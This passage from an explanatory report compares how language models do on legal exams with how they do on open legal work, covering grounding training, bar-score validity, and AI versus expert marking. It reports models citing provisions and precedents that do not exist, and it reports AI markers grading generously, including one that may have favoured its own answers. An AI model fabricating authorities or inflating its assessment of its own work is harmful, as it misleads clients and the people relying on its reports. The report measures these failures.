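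- Akarajaradwong and colleagues ranked 33 models on 500 questions from Thai court cases in November 2026. The best model scored 7.78 out of 10 when it could search the law, and the best open-weight model scored 6.39. Without a search tool, only five of the open-weight models could recall any Thai law.

The Thai scores cover the reasoning as well as the verdict, so they don't show how often a right verdict came with the wrong section. Counting non-existent provisions doesn't show this either, because a real provision can still be the wrong one. In the Taiwanese cases, GPT-OSS-120B had the lowest rate of non-existent provisions (9.9%) but an accuracy of only 0.3%. Nobody seems to have published a four-cell score for a late-2026 frontier model on bar questions, so it is unknown whether the mismatch between answers and cited law has shrunk.

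Smaller models can still attach doubtful authorities to right answers. On the 2026 Japanese question about managing another person's affairs, XLaw-JP-27B chose the correct option in all four runs. In the run that Shin printed, the model correctly rejected two of the statements under articles 697 and 702 of the Civil Code, which its search had supplied. It also reached the right conclusion on another statement, but added a Supreme Court docket number that was not in the supplied text and that Shin could not verify. If the gold authorities were those two articles, the run would count as a complete success under the four-cell score. Case citations therefore need a separate check against a database of decisions.

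### Training models to stay with the evidence

Two 2026 projects tried to make models keep to the legal text they receive. In EvidenceRL, a training method by Tamo and colleagues, the model writes eight responses to each question. Each response can earn one point for a valid format, one for the right option and up to two for how well the gold passage supports its explanation. To measure support, a separate program estimates the probability that the passage implies each sentence of the explanation and subtracts the probability that the passage contradicts it. Training then makes responses with above-average scores more likely.

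The paper gives the size of the bar-exam test as 173 questions, but its percentages fit 117. On that basis, the published rates for Llama 3.1 8B convert into a four-cell table, with "supported" meaning a score above 0.5 on a scale from −1 to 1:

| | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Right, supported | 22 | 48 |
| Right, not supported | 45 | 23 |
| Wrong, supported | 8 | 26 |
| Wrong, not supported | 42 | 20 |

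After training, the model got only four more questions right, but the number of right answers with supported explanations rose from 22 to 48. Wrong answers with supported explanations also rose, from 8 to 26. The share of supported explanations that led to the right option fell from 73% (22 of 30) to 65% (48 of 74). That drop could be chance, but there is no sign that support became a better guide to whether the answer was right. Tamo and colleagues warn that well-cited reasoning may look authoritative when its conclusion is wrong.

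The same training raised the share of right answers that were supported by 13 to 25 points in three other small models. Accuracy rose by 7.7 points in one of them and by less than a point in the other two. A much larger model, Llama 3.3 70B, had more joint successes without this training (59 of 117), mainly because it got 82% of the questions right.

In *Building Legal Reward Models for Grounding and Abstention*, Franzone, Noël and colleagues (2026) trained reward models to prefer answers that the supplied passages support, and to prefer a refusal when the passages are insufficient. Reward models score other models' responses and can guide their training. The legal training examples came mostly from criminal law in the Australian state of Victoria.

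The reward models were then tested on 117 American bar questions. For each question, the model received the gold passage, the correct option and one wrong option, so guessing would score 50%. Training raised Ministral 8B from 56.4% to 60.7% and Qwen3.5 27B from 60.7% to 61.5%, while Qwen3.5 9B stayed at 54.7%. The largest gain is only five questions, which could easily be due to chance.

On yes-or-no questions about American housing statutes, Ministral improved by 16.2 points. Before training it had almost always preferred "yes", so much of the gain came from reducing that bias. Franzone and colleagues suggest that staying with the evidence transfers between legal systems more easily than legal reasoning does. The bar results are consistent with this suggestion, but they measure only which option a model chooses. The team did not test whether using the reward models improves written answers.

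### A reporting template

A benchmark with gold authorities can report the joint score in a short table for each model and subject. It should also state whether an answer must cite all the gold articles or only one when a question has several. The example uses Liao's figures for Gemma in civil law.

| Item | Example |
|---|---|
| Questions, runs and usable responses | 118 questions, 5 runs, 588 responses |
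| Test condition | Closed-book, reasoning requested, citations not requested |
| Version of the law behind the gold authorities | No date given |
| Accuracy with a letter-only prompt | 69.5% |
| Accuracy with reasoning | 71.3% |
| Authority rate | 10.9% |
| Right option, gold authority cited | 8.2% (7.8% expected if unrelated) |
| – with no other provisions | 3.2% |
| – with other provisions as well | 4.9% |
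| Right option, gold authority not cited | 63.1% |
| – no citation | 22.1% |
| – other provisions only | 41.0% |
| Wrong option, gold authority cited | 2.7% |
| Wrong option, gold authority not cited | 26.0% |
| Citations of provisions or cases that do not exist | No figure |
| Share of other provisions that a lawyer would accept | No figure |

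## How well an exam score predicts legal work

When a company announces that its model has passed a bar exam, many readers will conclude that the model can do at least some of a lawyer's work. That conclusion needs two premises:

1. A person who passes the exam is competent to practise law.
2. A machine with the same score has the same competence.

People doubted the first premise long before language models existed. The second premise depends on whether people and machines are similar enough for one test to suit both.

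### What the exam predicts in people

A written exam covers only part of a lawyer's job. In *Enhancing the Validity and Fairness of Lawyer Licensing*, Merritt, Curcio and Kaufman point out that two days of writing cannot test whether someone can counsel clients, investigate facts, research novel issues or negotiate with the other side.

David Faigman and colleagues studied whether Nevada lawyers with high bar exam scores also tended to be good at the rest of the job. They obtained the first-attempt exam scores of 524 recently licensed lawyers and asked supervisors, colleagues and judges to rate these lawyers on 26 skills. Nevada Lawyer's *Bar Exam Study Findings* (2023) describes the link between Multistate Bar Examination scores and the ratings as "negligible, although positive".

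Judges rated lawyers about 0.15 points higher on a five-point scale for each additional standard deviation in MBE score. Supervisors rated them about 0.1 points higher, and colleagues rated them no higher. MBE scores explained at most 10% of the variation in any group's ratings. That corresponds to a correlation of no more than about 0.32, which is too weak to pick the better of two lawyers with any confidence.

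The true link could be somewhat stronger than the study found. The study included only lawyers who had eventually passed the exam, and the largest differences in competence might be between them and people who never passed. The lawyers also nominated their own raters, who may have been generous. Faigman, the dean of UC Law SF, had long criticised the exam's format, according to the school, and so was not a neutral observer.

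Some evidence suggests that the exam helps keep out the least suitable candidates, which is its official purpose. Kinsler's 2017 study of 7,256 Tennessee lawyers found that those who passed on the second attempt were twice as likely to face professional discipline as those who passed on the first. But discipline is rare, and many offences have little to do with knowing the law.

The first premise is roughly true if "competent" means having the minimum knowledge for a licence, but it is much weaker as a claim about scores above the pass mark. Even if Claude Opus 5.5 were a person, its score of 171 out of 175 would be poor evidence that it was a better lawyer than someone who scored 130.

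### Why the same score can mean less in a machine

Human candidates have abilities that the exam does not test. Most have spent years studying law. They can usually follow a long conversation, notice when a story doesn't make sense and ask about what is missing. Examiners can take much of this for granted, because people who learn enough law to pass normally pick up these abilities along the way.

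A language model may have learned the law without the broad abilities that a person needs to pass the exam. It has also read far more legal text than any student, so it may easily answer a question that a person would need months of study to answer. The same score may therefore be evidence of a much narrower ability in a model than in a person.

Examiners do much of the work for the candidate, as an inheritance question from *TW-LegalBench*, the Taiwanese benchmark, shows. A widowed parent gives one son NT$1.5 million to study abroad and the other son NT$1.5 million to open a shop, then dies leaving NT$3 million in cash. The candidate must work out how much the first son inherits.

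The answer is NT$2.25 million. Under article 1173 of the Civil Code, the money for the shop counts as an advance on the inheritance, but the money for studying does not. The sons therefore divide NT$4.5 million, made up of the 3 million in cash and the 1.5 million advance, and each is entitled to 2.25 million. The second son has already received 1.5 million of his share. All 13 models in the benchmark got this wrong, and 11 of them halved the cash.

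Hard as the question is, it would be harder in a lawyer's office:

- The exam question gives both gifts, with their amounts and purposes, and nobody disputes them. A client might not mention the shop at all, because only someone who knows article 1173 would realise that it matters. The brother might say that the money was a loan.
- The question has one issue. A real estate might also involve debts, tax or a will of doubtful validity, and the client would expect the lawyer to notice.
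- The candidate chooses from four amounts. Anyone whose calculation gives a fifth amount knows that something has gone wrong and can try again.
- The exam is Taiwanese, so Taiwanese law applies. If the parent had owned a house abroad, the lawyer would first have to work out which country's law governed it.

### How much a short list of options helps

*LEXAM* (2025), a benchmark built from 340 law exams at the University of Zurich, measured how much a closed set of answers helps models. The researchers took 385 questions, each with five statements, and asked models which combination of the statements was correct. They varied only the number of combinations offered, from four to all 32.

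| Options | Random guessing | GPT-4o | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Calculated score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 25% | 54% | 69% | 71% |
| 8 | 13% | 36% | 52% | 56% |
| 16 | 6% | 23% | 45% | 44% |
| 32 | 3% | 22% | 36% | 36% |

*LEXAM* links the falling scores to guessing and reliance on misleading cues, but there may be a simpler explanation. The last column shows the scores a model would get if it judged each statement correctly 81% of the time, with independent errors, and always picked the option closest to its judgments. These scores match Gemini's results well, even though the calculation assumes the same legal knowledge in every row.

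A short list of combinations hides many of a model's mistakes, as it does in the Japanese questions that list only a few. A client has no list to offer, so Gemini's 36% with every combination available is a better guide than its 69% with the short list to how often it could judge all five points correctly for a client.

### The case for multiple choice

Multiple-choice exams still have advantages. Experts write the questions, marking is cheap, human scores are available for comparison, and the results are hard to dispute. Longer answers are much harder to mark consistently. In *LEXAM*, three experts with Swiss law degrees independently marked the same 50 answers from 0 to 10, and their marks differed by about two points on average. When qualified people disagree that much, establishing a small improvement takes many answers and several markers.

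Multiple-choice scores are also useful for comparing models with very different abilities. *LEXAM* tested 26 models on 1,660 multiple-choice questions and 2,541 open ones, with AI programs marking the open answers. In its published scores, the correlation between the two formats is about 0.88. GPT-5 came first in both, and the smallest models were mostly near the bottom.

Multiple-choice scores are less reliable for predicting how models with similar scores will rank on open questions. GPT-5-nano and DeepSeek-V3 both got about 47% of the multiple-choice questions right, but GPT-5-nano scored 27 out of 100 on the open questions and DeepSeek-V3 scored 53. Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B both got about 30% on multiple choice, but scored 41 and 17 on the open questions. Even a perfect ranking would not show whether the best model was good enough to use.

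### Japanese essays marked by law professors

The written part of Japan's exam is much closer to a lawyer's work. In one question, a trader who owns a single truck agrees to buy five kilograms of matsutake mushrooms for 500,000 yen, payable on delivery at the seller's warehouse. The facts run to several hundred words, and the candidate must decide whether the seller can claim the price and explain why.

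In *Expert Evaluation of LLM's Open-Ended Legal Reasoning on the Japanese Bar Exam*, Choi, Sakaguchi and Yamada (2026) gave 21 of these questions to GPT-4o, o3 and Claude 3 Opus. Each model answered every question once with no help, once with sample answers to other questions, and once with both sample answers and the relevant statutes. Seven experts from a Japanese law faculty, one for each subject, marked the 189 answers.

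The answers averaged 25.6 out of 100. The experts rated 86% of them "Poor" (41 or below) and none "Excellent" (75 or above). In the real exam, a score below 25% means immediate failure. The best combination, Claude 3 Opus with sample answers and statutes, averaged 37.1.

The results for o3 are the most useful here because its reported multiple-choice score on the 2024 paper was close to the human average. On the 2021 to 2023 essays, it averaged about 30 out of 100, and the experts rated 53 of its 63 answers "Poor". A model can evidently match an average candidate on the multiple-choice questions and still come close to automatic failure on the essays.

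It is uncertain how close the AI's answers come to human ones, because the experts did not mark any human answers. Only one person marked each subject, and the marks varied widely between subjects. With no help, o3 averaged 51 in constitutional law and 11 in civil law. A strict civil-law marker could explain part of that difference.

The experts complained about missing or incorrect statutes in 34% of the answers they commented on when the models had only sample answers, and in 17% when the models also had the statutes. Complaints about weak application of the law to the facts fell only from 31% to 28%. Models made similar errors on single statements even when they had the right article. A law graduate who checked every reference also found that 67% of the cited precedents did not exist or did not match their source.

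All three models are old (Claude 3 Opus dates from early 2024 and o3 from April 2025), so their marks are a poor estimate of how a late-2026 model would score. They are better evidence that a model's multiple-choice and essay scores can differ.

### A Polish jury and an AI marker

Poland's National Appeal Chamber decides disputes over public contracts. Its members must pass an exam with 50 multiple-choice questions and a written judgment in an invented case. In *LLM-as-a-Judge is Bad, Based on AI Attempting the Exam* (2025), Karp, Kubaszewska and colleagues gave three models the 2025 exam under the same time limits as human candidates. Unlike the candidates, the models could search statutes and past rulings.

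The official jury marked the judgments. The researchers also had GPT-4o mark them, using the official criteria and a correct legal analysis of the case.

| Model | Multiple choice | Judgment, jury's mark | Judgment, GPT-4o's mark |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 74% | 37 | 88 |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 40% | 30 | 90 |
| Bielik 2.6 | 70% | 8 | 85 |

The pass mark for the judgment was 50 out of 100, so the jury failed all three, though GPT-4o would have passed them. (Claude's 40% is misleadingly low because it ran out of time after answering 30 questions, 20 of them correctly.) Bielik, a small Polish model, was only four percentage points behind GPT-4.1 on multiple choice, but its judgment was far worse.

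The largest disagreement was over the use of legal provisions, which was worth 30 points. The jury gave every model 0 and GPT-4o gave every model 28. The models' judgments cited provisions that did not apply or did not exist, and GPT-4.1 based part of its reasoning on a problem that was not in the case. The writing made these errors easy to miss. Jury members said GPT-4.1's judgment "looks legitimate until you read it carefully".

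This was one case with three judgments, and the jury apparently knew that machines had written them. Neither point is likely to explain a gap of 51 to 77 marks. GPT-4o also did not detect the difference in quality that the jury saw between GPT-4.1 and Bielik.

AI marking can work better than this. *LEXAM* used three AI markers with a prompt that two legal experts had refined, and took the lowest of the three marks. In a test on 50 answers, this mark was usually closer to the average of two human experts' marks than the third expert's mark was. GPT-4o gave the highest marks of the AI markers that *LEXAM* compared, which fits the Polish result. An AI-marked essay score therefore means little until someone has compared the marker with experts on the same kind of answer.

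### Taiwan's two pass marks

The Taiwanese essay results depend on AI markers too. *TW-LegalBench* includes 117 essay questions, which lawyers, judges and prosecutors all have to answer. GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, both among the 13 models tested, marked each answer as right, partly right, wrong or missing on each point in the official marking guide.

To qualify as a lawyer, a candidate must finish in the top third of those who reach the essay stage and score about 350 out of 900 on the legal subjects. Five models reached that level. The threshold for judges and prosecutors is roughly the top 5–10%, and no model reached it. The best model, Qwen3-235B, scored more than 100 points below the top 3% of human candidates.

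The five passes are doubtful because AI programs marked the models' answers, while people marked the human candidates' answers. *TW-LegalBench* warns against using the results to decide whether models would beat law graduates. If the AI programs marked even a fraction as generously as GPT-4o did in Poland, some of the passes would have been fails under stricter marking. The models' failure to reach the higher threshold is more convincing, since generous marking would have made it easier to reach.

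GPT-5's essays got 166 of the 580 individually marked points fully right and never mentioned 185 others. The next three models also left out about 30% of the points. Multiple-choice candidates rarely have this problem, because the options show what the question is about.

Models with similar multiple-choice scores also performed very differently on the essays. GPT-4o got 66% of the multiple-choice questions right and Qwen3-235B got 69%, but in the essays GPT-4o got 52 points fully right and Qwen got 115.

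### Current models on Thai court cases

The Thai test by Akarajaradwong and colleagues includes models from late 2026. On the bar examiners' marking scale, an answer with the wrong verdict gets at most 4 out of 10, and one with the right verdict can get anything from 0 to 10 depending on its reasoning, so guessing who wins earns little credit. Three AI markers apply the scale, and the median of their marks is the final score.

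With a search tool, Claude Fable 5.1 scored 7.78, GPT-6.1 Sol 7.28 and Claude Opus 5.5 7.03. A mark of 7 or 8 means the right verdict with "good" reasoning. These models would probably write much better Japanese essays than the three models Choi and colleagues tested.

The leading models lost few marks by failing to find the relevant law. When the researchers supplied the sections the court had applied, the top five scored between 7.58 and 8.04, within 0.4 points of their scores with search. They therefore lost most of the remaining two or so points in applying the law, unless the AI markers tend to give less than full marks even to answers that deserve them. Citation accuracy explained only 13% of the variation in score among a given model's answers.

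This test is more open than a multiple-choice exam, but it still leaves out a large part of legal work. The facts come from finished court decisions, so a judge has already settled what happened. The questions also specify which issues the model must decide.

### One model on exams and contracts

Shin tested Claude Opus 5.5 on contracts as well as the bar exam. The contract tasks use the Japanese government's model contracts for start-ups, which come with an official commentary.

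In the drafting task, the model writes a whole contract from a term sheet, which lists what the parties have agreed. The marker checks whether the contract includes each item on the list. In the review task, the model acts for the start-up and receives a description of the deal and one clause from the other side. It lists the risks, suggests points to negotiate and rewrites the clause. The marker counts how many of three to six points from the commentary the answer covers.

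| Task | Claude Opus 5.5 | XLaw-JP-27B | Gemma 4 12B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2026 bar exam, out of 175 | 171 | 130 | 101 |
| Drafting, 6 contracts | 0.978 | 0.829 | 0.794 |
| Review, 93 clauses | 0.475 | 0.240 | 0.228 |

Opus came close to full marks on the exam and in drafting, but covered less than half of the review points (0.475). Sensible advice that isn't in the commentary earns nothing, so this share differs from an exam percentage and does not mean that half the advice was wrong. Shin gives no score for a human lawyer, so it is unclear whether 0.475 is poor or quite good.

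Opus had turned the commentary into the checklists, and it also marked the answers, including its own. Shin warns that Opus may have favoured its own answers, which would make both of its contract scores too high.

The difference between the two tasks still makes sense, because a term sheet lists what the contract has to contain, while a reviewer has to think of risks that nobody has mentioned. In one example, a trademark licensee has to try to obey trademark law and ask before using similar marks. The main point in the commentary is that if the licensee misuses the mark, anyone can ask for the registration to be cancelled under article 53 of the Trademark Act, so the owner could lose the trademark because of the licensee's conduct.

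Opus identified this risk. XLaw-JP-27B missed it and instead wrote a fluent list of general concerns about royalties, the length of the licence and quality control. A client without legal training might find the two reviews equally convincing.

Results from the smaller models are weak evidence that exam skill does not carry over to this task. XLaw-JP-27B beat Gemma by 29 points on the 2026 exam, but their review scores were almost the same. After the fine-tuning that raised the underlying model's exam scores, its drafting score fell from 0.816 to 0.769 and its review score from 0.240 to 0.220, even though the training material included 91 contract reviews. The drops are small enough to be chance, but there was no sign that the fine-tuning helped. Shin restored both scores with separate training on contracts.

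### Where AI did better than experts

People do not always do better than AI on open questions. Stanford Law School's *AI Outperforms Law Professors in Stanford Law Study* (June 2026) describes an experiment with 16 American law professors. The professors wrote 40 questions that students might ask about contract law, and answered them. They then compared pairs of answers nearly 3,000 times, without knowing who or what had written them, and preferred the AI answer 75% of the time.

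The professors flagged 3.5% of the AI answers as harmful to students' learning, compared with 12% of their colleagues' answers. The researchers had matched the AI answers to the human ones in length and structure, so longer answers do not explain the difference.

This study includes the human comparison that the Japanese essays lack. It also gives reason not to read too much into low marks alone, because a strict marker with a checklist might have scored the professors' answers badly too. But the task was "short-answer tutoring in contracts courses", according to the paper's abstract, quoted in University of Copenhagen's *Law Professors prefer AI* (2026). A student's question is usually about one point of law, and no client loses money if the answer leaves something out. The result is good evidence that AI can explain law well, but weaker evidence that it can handle a case.

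Models may also follow the law more consistently than judges do. *Judge AI* (2026) gave GPT a simulated criminal appeal that researchers had earlier given to professional judges and law students. Versions of the case differed in whether the defendant was sympathetic and whether precedent favoured upholding the conviction. GPT followed the precedent and largely ignored whether the defendant was sympathetic, while the judges did not consistently follow the precedent.

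*Silicon Formalism* (2026), a companion study, notes that GPT behaved like the law students in that experiment. GPT and the students did better than the judges by the study's standard, under which any departure from the law is an error. Someone who thinks judges should sometimes look beyond precedent would read the result differently. On either view, GPT resembled people who take bar exams more than people who have practised law for years.

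Some legal work is nearly as closed-ended as an exam. Before the Polish chamber considers an appeal, someone must check the filing date, the fee and whether the other parties received notice. Karp and colleagues tested models on these checks in 101 real cases, where every answer was in the file. GPT-4.1 was right about 98% of the time. A good multiple-choice score is a reasonable guide to such work, but the same model got only 37 out of 100 when writing the judgment.
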